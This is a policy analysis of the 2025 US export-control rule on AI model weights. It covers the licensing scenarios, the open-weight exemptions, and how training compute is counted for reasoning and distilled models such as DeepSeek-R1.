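These requirements didn't affect foreign customers who used a model through an API. The guidelines for approved data centers also let customers rent computing power to run a model rather than train one. Under the guidelines, BIS would restrict such access abroad only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. This gave cloud companies some assurance that foreign sites wouldn't face stricter rules than domestic ones.

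Because access was unrestricted, the control also did not cover the output users received from a model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the debate over chips and weights has obscured this issue. A foreign user who obtained dangerous technical instructions through an API would not have needed the weights. BIS relied on developers' safeguards to prevent this.

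### An American laboratory in Malaysia

Suppose an American laboratory has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that is more capable than any published model, and wants to keep a copy in its own data center in Malaysia to serve customers in the region. Copying the weights there is an export, so ECCN 4E091 requires a license unless an exception applies.

Under License Exception AIA, the laboratory does not need to apply for a license, because it is itself the recipient, it is headquartered in the United States, and Malaysia is not under a US arms embargo. Once the laboratory has brought the building up to the standard of paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, it can send the weights without notifying BIS. Customers in Kuala Lumpur can use the model through its API.

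If the laboratory imported its chips as an approved data center operator, it also needs BIS's permission to train a new controlled model in Malaysia. It can fine-tune the existing model there, using up to 25 percent of the original training operations, or 5 × 10^25 in this case.

If the building falls short of the security standard, the laboratory has to apply for a license. The outcome is hard to predict because the provision BIS enacted sets no presumption against an American company, but the preamble sets a presumption of denial for exports to Malaysia.

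### A French company with a customer in India

A French company trains a closed model on 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a data center near Paris, using Nvidia chips that are subject to US rules. The model is again more advanced than any with published weights. A bank in Mumbai wants to buy a copy to run on its own servers.

The chips bring the weights under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule, although neither company is American and the file never passes through the United States. The French company needs a license from BIS. It can't use License Exception AIA, however secure the bank's data center is, because the bank has its headquarters in India. Its application faces a presumption of denial under both the regulation and the preamble.

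The company can still serve the bank. It can sell API access from Paris, or it can use License Exception AIA to put the weights in its own secure facility in Mumbai and let the bank send queries there. The Mumbai facility would suit a customer that wants fast answers, but not one that wants to run the model without sending its data to the developer. If the buyer were the Indian subsidiary of a German manufacturer, the French company could send it the weights, provided the subsidiary stored them securely.

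These requirements depend on the number of operations used to train the model. If the company had trained an equally capable model on 9 × 10^25 operations, it could have sold the bank a copy without a license under ECCN 4E091.

### A cloud provider with a foreign-owned customer

Suppose an American cloud provider rents chips in Oregon to a company in Texas owned by an Indonesian telecommunications group. The company uses them to train a closed model from scratch, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the model outperforms every published one. When training ends, the provider transfers the weights to the company's servers in Texas.

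That transfer is within the United States, so it isn't an export and needs no license. Red flag 28 still applies because the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Indonesia. The provider has to ask whether the customer intends to send the weights abroad. If the customer credibly answers that the weights will stay in Texas, the provider can record the answer and deliver them.

If the customer plans to send the weights to Jakarta, someone has to obtain a license first, because License Exception AIA does not cover a transfer to the Indonesian parent. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The same requirement could apply even if no file leaves Texas, because the subsidiary also makes an export to Indonesia if it gives access to the weights to an engineer the parent has sent from Jakarta.

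The provider would have had less freedom to do this work in Ireland, even though Ireland was a listed country. To receive chips there under License Exception AIA, it would have had to certify that it wouldn't use them to train controlled models for companies with parents outside the listed countries. It would have needed BIS's permission before starting the training run there, rather than only having to ask its customer where the weights were going, as it did in Oregon.

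## How the open-weight exemption worked

Each of those examples assumed a closed model more capable than any published one. The license requirement might not have applied if a better model had been free to download, and it would not have applied if the developer had published its own weights. The two notes to ECCN 4E091 made these exclusions. Note 1 covered published weights and models built on them. BIS said in the preamble that Note 2 covered closed models less capable than the best published one, but the note compares numbers of training operations, which can give a different answer.

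### Why BIS left open weights out

BIS was partly following the EAR's general exclusion of published information, which Note 1 invokes by citing section 734.7. Under that section, technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. BIS had made exceptions to this exclusion for some encryption software and for computer files used to make guns, but it chose not to make one for model weights.

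Some models that people call open may not have met this definition. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. BIS did not discuss such licenses and treated "open-weight" and "published" as the same thing.

The Commerce Department had studied open models six months earlier, in the 2024 report by its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to monitor these models rather than restrict them. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also thought that prohibiting releases would make evidence harder to collect, because researchers and regulators learn about the risks from models they can access.

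NTIA wanted officials to identify specific risks, set a threshold for each in advance and prepare possible responses, so that monitoring would lead to decisions. Like Heim and Koessler, it accepted training compute only as a first filter for finding models that deserved a closer look. It paid particular attention to the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in published weights. But NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks effectively.

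In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the same position on export controls. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use published weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and governments could test the models themselves. Small companies could build products that the large laboratories lacked the expertise to make, as BIS said had happened with many of the best translation apps. Closed weights offered fewer of these benefits because only the developer, companies that negotiated with it, and anyone who stole the weights could use them.

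These findings were about the models of January 2025, and BIS expected models to improve. Yet the exemption had no upper limit and no review date. If, a year later, a company had published a model trained with 10^27 operations, Note 1 would have excluded it automatically. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the rule included none of the thresholds that NTIA had recommended.

### The objection that the easiest weights to divert went free

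BIS worried that a single diverted copy could spread everywhere, but published weights are available to everyone from the start. A laboratory with a closed model far ahead of its rivals would have needed a license to send the weights to one bank in Mumbai, but not to post them online, where the bank, a terrorist group and the Chinese military could all download them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to the different treatment of closed and open models on the day BIS released the rule. Vice president Daniel Castro called it "a glaring and counterproductive imbalance" (ITIF 2025). He argued that American developers of closed models would face burdens that foreign competitors could avoid by using open ones, and that the rule would do little about the risks it was meant to address.

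The argument about competition is the weaker of the two if Note 2 worked as BIS described it. A closed model would have needed a license only while it was better than every open model, so a competitor relying on open models would have had an inferior product. American companies would still have lost some sales to buyers willing to accept a less capable model.

The argument about risk is harder to answer. BIS argued that open models were still behind the frontier and did more good than harm, and that developers did not publish their most advanced weights. It was relying on companies' commercial interests to keep the most powerful weights unpublished. That was a fair assumption about laboratories that make their money by selling access, but a less safe one about a company like Meta, which had published its largest model, or about developers who might publish to escape the control, as CSIS had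 warned.

The exemption also meant that the control could only delay the spread of a capability, because a closed model's weights would no longer be worth restricting once an open model matched it. BIS seems to have accepted this, since it wrote that it wanted powerful models to spread in a "structured, staged manner". A delay of a few weeks would hardly justify a licensing system, but a year would give governments and companies some time to prepare their defenses.

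### Note 1 and models built on published weights

A model is closed if a company makes it by fine-tuning a published model and keeps the result private. Without a special provision, the company might have needed a license to send it abroad, even though most of the training had gone into weights that anyone could download.

Note 1 therefore excluded models "derived" from published ones unless the additional training went over an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the figure in Note 2, whichever was higher. The Note 2 figure, called T here, is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. So

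allowance = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × T).

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the number in the note is binding. The note's number also fits the rest of the rule better, because a quarter of T is more than 2.5 × 10^25 only when T is above 10^26, the point at which Note 2 begins to raise the threshold for closed models. With the preamble's number, the percentage would have replaced the fixed amount once T passed 8 × 10^25, before Note 2 had any effect.

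BIS described the permitted training as "relatively small", but it was about two-thirds of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. By the 6ND formula, the allowance was enough to train that model on another 10 trillion tokens.

In January 2025, Note 1's allowance for further training made no practical difference for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. ECCN 4E091 covered a model only if its total training, including that of the published base, came to at least 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B had used 3.8 × 10^25, so a company could add almost 6.2 × 10^25 before it reached the threshold, even without the allowance. The fixed allowance mattered only if the base had used at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, about twice as many as Llama.

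The allowance would have mattered a good deal for larger base models. Suppose a published model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and T is no higher than 10^26. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations, its closed model totals 1.1 × 10^26, and Note 1 excludes it from the control. If the company adds 3 × 10^25 instead, it exceeds the allowance and needs a license or an exception to export the weights.

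The note measured additional training from the published model, so a developer could have reduced the count by publishing an intermediate version. For example, a laboratory could have pretrained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, published those weights, and then used up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations on private post-training. It could then have exported the finished model without a license under ECCN 4E091, although the total was well above 10^26. Heim and Koessler had put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of the total, or 1.5 × 10^24 operations in this case, which is well within the allowance. Publishing the base model would have made it available to competitors, a serious disadvantage for the laboratory. That disadvantage would have been smaller if post-training supplied most of what customers paid for, and the control would then have missed the work that made the model valuable.

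The published base model was outside the EAR. A company's private model derived from it was still subject to the EAR even if Note 1 excluded it from ECCN 4E091, so supplying it to a sanctioned buyer or for weapons work might have required a license.

Weights that a developer planned to publish counted as closed until their release. An American company that wanted a Brazilian university to test its model a month before release might have needed a license and faced a presumption of denial if training the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations. Publishing the weights required no license. BIS also wrote in its guidelines for approved data centers, reproduced by AGORA, that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

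### Note 2 and closed models behind the best published one

Note 2 was meant to spare developers from needing export licenses for closed models that were already less powerful than an open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that someone planning to use AI against the United States would have "no incentive" to steal a closed model when a more powerful one was free to download.

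To apply the note, someone first had to identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The next step was to estimate T, the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer than T operations was outside the entry. Because the entry covered only models with at least 10^26 operations in the first place, the effective threshold for a closed model was

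threshold = max(10^26, T).

The same figure could raise the allowance in Note 1:

| Operations needed to match the best published model (T) | Threshold for a closed model | Allowance for training added to a published model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

An exporter could have applied this test without benchmarking its model. It already knew the model's operation count and needed only an official value for T to compare it with. That may be why BIS wrote the note in terms of operations, although BIS didn't explain the choice.

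BIS did not say which benchmarks to use or how to combine them. The choice would have mattered when two published models were close, since one might be better at mathematics and the other at programming. A closed model could also score below the best open model overall and still be much better at planning a biological experiment. A malicious group would then have a reason to steal it, contrary to what BIS assumed.

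Estimating T would have been even harder. One way is to collect published models whose compute and benchmark scores are known, draw a curve through the most efficient ones, and find the number of operations at which the curve reaches the best open model's score. With few models near the top, the estimate might be no more precise than a range of 1.5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. The developer of a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations could not tell from that range whether it needed a license.

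### Where the preamble and the note disagree

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". A few paragraphs later, it summarized Note 2 as a comparison of training operations. It apparently saw no conflict between the two descriptions.

Outside readers generally took the first description as the rule. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, wrote that the thresholds would "automatically adjust upward as open weight models advance". The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg similarly told clients in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that closed models less powerful than the best open one were exempt even if their training used more than 10^26 operations. Whether such models were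 exempt depended on how much compute it took to match the open model.

Suppose first that other developers would need at least 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model. T and the threshold for closed models are then both 3 × 10^26. A weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations needs no license under ECCN 4E091, according to both the preamble and the note.

Suppose the best published model is exactly as capable, but its developer has published a way to train it with 3 × 10^24 operations. T is then 3 × 10^24, far below 10^26, so the threshold for closed models doesn't move. The same closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would be exempt under the preamble because anyone can download a better model, but it still needs a license.

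This second case was realistic in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-V3 with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations and described its methods in a technical report. The model showed that a developer could get strong results with a small fraction of the threshold.

The note could also exempt a closed model that was better than any published model. If T is 3 × 10^26, a laboratory with secret training methods might use 2 × 10^26 operations and still outperform the best open model. Note 2 would exclude the laboratory's model because its operation count is below T, although the preamble would have kept it controlled. BIS had good reason to expect this, since it attributed closed developers' lead partly to proprietary algorithms. Note 2 therefore favored closed developers with efficient secret methods over those who used more compute to build weaker models, which conflicted with the control's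 purpose of restricting the most capable models.

The preamble's version would have avoided both errors, but BIS would have had to check each exporter's benchmark scores, which a company could lower by testing its model carelessly or with poorly chosen prompts.

### Whose methods count

T also depends on whose training methods one assumes. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred only to the number of operations "needed" to train an equally capable model, but the note specifies the most efficient published methods. Therefore, neither the open model's actual operation count nor the closed developer's own experience determines T.

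Suppose a company publishes a model that it trained inefficiently with 3 × 10^26 operations, when already published methods could get the same result with 9 × 10^25. The rule uses the 9 × 10^25 figure, so the threshold stays at 10^26. The threshold can rise if a company publishes a model's weights but keeps its methods secret. Even if the company used only 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 if the best published methods would need that many. If the company had also published its methods at the outset, the threshold would have stayed lower for everyone's closed models.

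Better training methods tend to reduce the number of operations needed to match a given model. BIS anticipated this and specified, in a sentence absent from the preamble, that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This was meant to give exporters certainty. Without it, a model that was exempt in March could have needed a license in June because someone had published a better training algorithm.

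The sentence is less clear about what happens when a better open model is released. Suppose T is 3 × 10^26 and a better open model appears that takes only 5 × 10^25 operations to match with newly published methods. If the sentence only kept the old model's estimate from falling, T would fall to 5 × 10^25 and the threshold would return to 10^26. Closed models of 2 × 10^26 operations would need licenses again, even though the free alternative had improved. A more sensible reading is that T could never fall, so the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, though an efficient open model still could not raise it.

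Under a third reading, which comes closest to the preamble, officials might have calculated T with methods from a fixed date, such as January 2025, so that algorithmic progress didn't lower it. A new open model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train with the latest methods might have taken 4 × 10^26 with the older ones. The threshold would then rise to 4 × 10^26, and the weaker closed model of 2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt. T would follow the capability of open models rather than the compute used to train them. But the note refers to the "most efficient" published methods without giving a date, and officials would have had to estimate how much compute the older methods needed to reach a level of performance that nobody had reached with them. BIS could have adopted this reading in guidance, but an exporter could not safely have assumed it.

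### Who would have decided

The note gave exporters two ways to find out whether a closed model was exempt. They could ask BIS to classify the model, or they could classify it themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The AI Safety Institute tested models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department.

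The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave these two bodies a larger role in the preamble than in the note, referring to the most powerful open-weight model "as determined by" them. The note let exporters rely on the bodies' opinions "should such opinions have been published", but it did not require the bodies to make any determination. BIS therefore allowed for the possibility that there would be no published opinions.

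Neither body appears to have published such an opinion. They had only four months before BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, and there was little immediate need for an opinion. The best open models of early 2025 were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so T would probably have been too low to change the threshold.

Without an opinion or guidance, a developer would have had trouble classifying its own model, because the note did not provide for a company to choose benchmarks, estimate T and rely on the result. The cautious course would have been to submit a classification request to BIS, which would then have had to estimate T itself. The developer could calculate its own operation count in minutes, but it would have had to wait for the government to supply the number to compare it with, which would have removed much of the convenience of this measure.

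### When someone else publishes a model

Note 2 referred to the most advanced model that anyone in any country had published. A foreign company could therefore have changed the export status of an American model.

Suppose an American laboratory wants to sell an Indian company the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and on Monday the sale requires a license. On Tuesday a Chinese company publishes a model that other developers using published methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The American model was trained with fewer operations than the new value of T, so ECCN 4E091 no longer covers it, even though the regulations haven't changed. The laboratory would still want an official opinion before relying on this. If it had sent the weights without a license on Monday, Tuesday's release would presumably not have excused the violation.

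The release would also have affected several other provisions of the rule that used ECCN 4E091 to define their scope. An approved data center operator could have trained closed models of up to 3 × 10^26 operations in Malaysia without asking BIS. American cloud providers would no longer have had to treat training such models for foreign-owned customers as a red flag. The security conditions for storing weights abroad would have stopped applying to these models, and the Note 1 allowance would have risen to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

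BIS could defend this result by pointing to foreign availability, since the Indian company could download an equally good Chinese model. However, the benchmarks in Note 2 measured general capability, while the danger might lie in a specialized skill that the Chinese model lacked. The laboratory's model would have stopped being controlled whether or not it had such a skill.

Notes 1 and 2 did not address stolen weights posted online. If a leaked copy of a leading closed model counted as published, the theft would have ended the control on that model and might have raised the threshold for others. BIS had protected only "intentional" publication in its data center guidelines, which suggests that it distinguished deliberate releases from leaks, but it did not repeat the word in either note. An agency would be reluctant to let a theft change its rules, even though the weights would be just as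 available as if they had been released deliberately.

The American laboratory would have needed a license if the Chinese company had matched that performance with 3 × 10^24 operations and published its methods. The Indian company could have downloaded the Chinese model just as easily, but T would have stayed below the threshold. The laboratory could have submitted a classification request citing the preamble's promise to exempt less powerful models, but BIS could have cited the note to reject the request.

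## How reasoning training changed what a compute count measures

On January 20, 2025, a week after the export rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The company built it from DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute was about a thirtieth of BIS's threshold. The extra training took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as training V3. R1 solved most of the problems on a hard mathematics exam, while the base model had solved about one in six.

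BIS based its count of operations on research about pretraining, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's prediction loss by about 11 percent. Compute relates to capability differently in reinforcement learning, but BIS's count adds the operations from both together.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND formula. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took only 5,000, less than 0.2 percent of the total. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

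Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two reasoning models that the company made from V3's base version. They trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions written by people. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. A program then checked each answer against the known solution, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward for being right and for using the required format. The algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scored each answer against the others in its group:

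A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, then A_i is about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. GRPO saves a lot of computation compared with PPO, an older algorithm, because it doesn't need a second model of similar size to predict rewards.

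Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. The model also learned to use more computation on each problem. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and both their length and the score jumped when the developers raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

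R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the developers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational examples before starting reinforcement learning. They then used the resulting model to help produce a larger set of examples, fine-tuned the base model again on those, and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning.

The gains were uneven. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME. It scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 59.1 for V3, and 90.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 88.5 for V3. Guo and colleagues saw no large improvement over V3 in software engineering, where they had done little reinforcement learning because the tests take a long time to run. The V3 scores are an imperfect baseline because DeepSeek had already used an early R1 model to teach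 reasoning to the released version of V3. The AIME comparison doesn't have this problem because it starts from the base model.

Guo and colleagues put the reasoning work at 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same rental rate. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating examples for fine-tuning took the rest.

R1-Zero's training probably used an even smaller share of V3's pretraining operations than of its chip-hours. If every answer R1-Zero generated had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to train on it, that comes to 6 × 10^22 operations, or 2 percent of V3's pretraining. This estimate omits some work, including the comparisons between tokens, which require many operations in very long answers, but most answers were far below the limit. R1-Zero used nearly 4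 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining, which is consistent with chips usually running less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

DeepSeek published the weights, so Note 1 would have exempted R1 regardless of its operation count. But even if an American company had trained the same model and kept the weights private, the training would have taken about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 threshold above which BIS required a license.

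### What counted as an operation

In a technical note to ECCN 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required exporters to count the operations in "all steps in the pre-training and subsequent training process", regardless of hardware or implementation. They could leave out the "collection and curation of the input training data". BIS illustrated the count with a single network layer and arrived at 6ND, the standard formula for training compute.

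Fine-tuning and the training part of reinforcement learning therefore counted in full. Experiments on other models, such as the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model with which DeepSeek prepared for R1, apparently didn't. The definition also counted an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, although chips process 8-bit numbers faster and BIS's measure of chip power, TPP, adjusts for the number of bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers.

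BIS was clearer about fine-tuning than President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the same threshold for reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have taken a model just below the threshold, trained it much further, and argued that neither stage exceeded 10^26 operations. Their paper covers the order, the EU's AI Act and a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, but not the export rule.

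They did not want every operation to count, though. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed including fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. They took this figure from DeepMind's 2022 scaling law. Because random variation in the loss is about 1 percent, they looked for the extra compute that would lower the loss by 2 percent, a statistically detectable improvement:

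0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more training compute, which they rounded up to 15.

R1 is a strong counterexample to this proposal. Its reasoning training used about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3, so none of it would have counted, even though it greatly improved the model's mathematics. The 15 percent figure is the amount of additional pretraining that produces a detectable change in loss, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can change what a model does with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledged in a footnote that some fine-tuning methods drastically improve performance using 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

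BIS avoids this mistake by counting everything, but this would not have changed R1's export status. An extra 5 percent of compute changes a model's status only if the model was already within about 5 percent of the threshold.

### Teachers, students and synthetic data

Distillation can transfer reasoning ability for even less compute. A strong "teacher" model answers many questions with its reasoning written out, and the developer trains a "student" model on those answers. The student doesn't have to discover good methods by trial and error.

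DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples. Guo and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models reasoned better than the ordinary versions. Three passes through the examples would have taken at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations for the 32-billion-parameter model, even if every example had been the maximum length. That is less than one six-thousandth of BIS's threshold.

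Pistillo and Villalobos saw a loophole here. A company could train an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that fell below it. Neither the executive order nor the AI Act dealt with this, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had done so in another technical note in the export rule, published a month before their paper. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's count. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add all the operations used to train the teacher.

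If several unpublished models together supplied more than 10 percent, only the largest model's training counted. BIS also ruled out double counting, so if one model had helped train two teachers, its operations counted only once toward the student's total.

This closes the loophole for a student that learns mainly from a teacher, but the official total jumps when the share of training spent on the teacher's answers passes the 10 percent limit. Suppose a laboratory has a closed teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It pretrains a smaller closed model on ordinary web text with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses 5 × 10^24 more to train it on the teacher's answers. The answers account for about 6 percent of the student's training, so the official total is 8.5 × 10^25 and the weights need no license. If the laboratory uses 10^25 operations on the answers instead, their share is 11 percent, so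 the teacher's training also counts and the total is more than 3.9 × 10^26.

A 10 percent limit would have suited a developer that pretrained a model on large amounts of machine-written text. It is poorly suited to distilling reasoning, because that usually happens in post-training and takes a small part of the compute. When DeepSeek distilled reasoning from an R1 model into V3, all of V3's post-training took 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2 percent. A closed American model made that way would have stayed far below 10 percent.

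The note also required information that an exporter might not have. A developer that bought a teacher model's answers through another company's API would have to find out how many operations that company had used, and most leading developers keep that number secret. One of the main arguments for a compute threshold was that a developer could work out its own total without asking anyone.

Compute used to generate published data didn't count. A laboratory could have published its synthetic dataset online and left the teacher model's compute out of its calculation, although competitors could then have used the data too. Many developers also train on machine-written text unintentionally. Guo and colleagues say that V3's base model learned only from web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge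 from those models indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such data in the last phase of pretraining.

American developers, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese companies of collecting their models' answers in bulk through APIs to train competing models. A license requirement for weights does little to stop this because no weights are transferred. In theory, the distillation note could have covered a foreign company's model. If the company trained a closed model on US-controlled chips and took more than 10 percent of its training from an American model above the threshold, the new model would have counted as above the threshold too. To enforce this, BIS would have needed to know what was in the company's training data, and the company could have avoided the control by publishing the model's weights.

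BIS's security conditions for storing weights abroad required high-output services to use a narrow API that prevented "model extraction attacks", according to the text reproduced by AGORA. But a set of answers is much smaller than the weights of a large model. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have taken up no more than 105 gigabytes, compared with 810 for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. An API slow enough to take six months to leak the Llama weights could deliver all those examples in about 24 days. The condition also didn't apply to a developer serving its model from a data center in Virginia, because that developer doesn't export the weights.

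How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that it and related methods could cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. They recommended covering every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, and lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations in the United States, for models made by such methods. Some of their evidence concerns model size rather than compute, such as TinyBERT being 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

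The first recommendation is sounder for export licensing because it doesn't require estimating how much compute was saved. It would have removed BIS's abrupt cutoff, but a developer that trained a tiny model on a few thousand of the teacher model's answers would have needed a license to export it.

### Samples a model generates for itself

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generates itself. BIS did not say whether generating those answers counts as training or as collecting training data, and the choice can more than double the compute count for this stage.

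At 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, a stage in which the model generates k tokens for every one that the developer trains on costs

(2k + 6) × N operations

for each token used in training. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero on every answer it generated, so k was 1 and generation made up a quarter of the total. Many developers are more selective. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every answer has the same reward and GRPO learns almost nothing from the group. Discarding such groups before the training pass saves compute. If a developer keeps one sample in four, k is 4 and the stage costs 14N. Generation is then 8 of every 14 operations, and the full count is 2.3 times the count for training alone.

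The technical notes can be read in several ways. An exporter who wanted a low total could have argued that generating samples is "collection" of data, which BIS excluded. BIS could have replied that reinforcement learning requires samples, so generating them is one of "all steps" in the process.

The note on synthetic data allows a third reading. The note treats a data-generating model and its "variants", such as checkpoints (versions saved during training), as a single model. During reinforcement learning, each batch of answers comes from a recent version of the model being trained. The answers may therefore count as data generated by another version of the same model, in which case the exporter adds the operations used to generate them only if training on them accounts for more than 10 percent of the total. The rule against double counting would keep the model's earlier training from being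 counted twice. It is unclear whether "the data" includes samples that the developer discarded.

The choice of reading could have decided whether a company needed a license. The table shows two closed models whose developers keep one sample in four. Model A's pretraining took 7 × 10^25 operations, and training on its own samples took 1.8 × 10^25. The corresponding figures for Model B were 9 × 10^25 and 0.6 × 10^25.

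| What the exporter counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 8.8 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Training, and generating the samples kept | 9.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| Training, and generating all samples | 1.12 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

Each model exceeds the threshold only if discarded samples count, but the synthetic data note might affect them differently. Training on samples makes up 20 percent of Model A's operations, so the note would apply, and whether Model A needs a license would depend on the meaning of "the data". For Model B the share is 6 percent, so the note would add nothing to its count, and the model would need a license only if BIS treated generation itself as a training step.

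The EU was more explicit than BIS about what counts. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the preamble to the AI Act includes computation for activities meant to improve a model before its release, and names synthetic data generation as an example. Similar wording from BIS would have made the count more complete but harder to check, because records of chip use don't show which samples went into which model.

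### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

The ambiguity mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but it became more important as developers expanded that stage. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the company said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. OpenAI had said that its o3 model used ten times as much training compute as its predecessor, o1. In May 2025, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI argued in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* that this pace could not last. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year and could then grow only as fast as training compute overall.

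These companies gave comparisons rather than operation counts, and xAI had a commercial reason to stress the size of its effort. Their statements are still good evidence that reinforcement learning had grown from a negligible share of training compute to a major share for some models. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining because fine-tuning added about 1 percent. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, that method misses half of the total.

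What the extra compute buys depends on how far the developer has already gone. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study this, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for the reasoning work on R1. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula:

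R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the model's performance, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the performance at the start, A is the ceiling that performance approaches with a given training method, and C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain from R₀ to A. B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid achieves 91 percent of the possible gain, and increasing compute to a hundred times C_mid adds only 8 percentage points, for a total of 99 percent.

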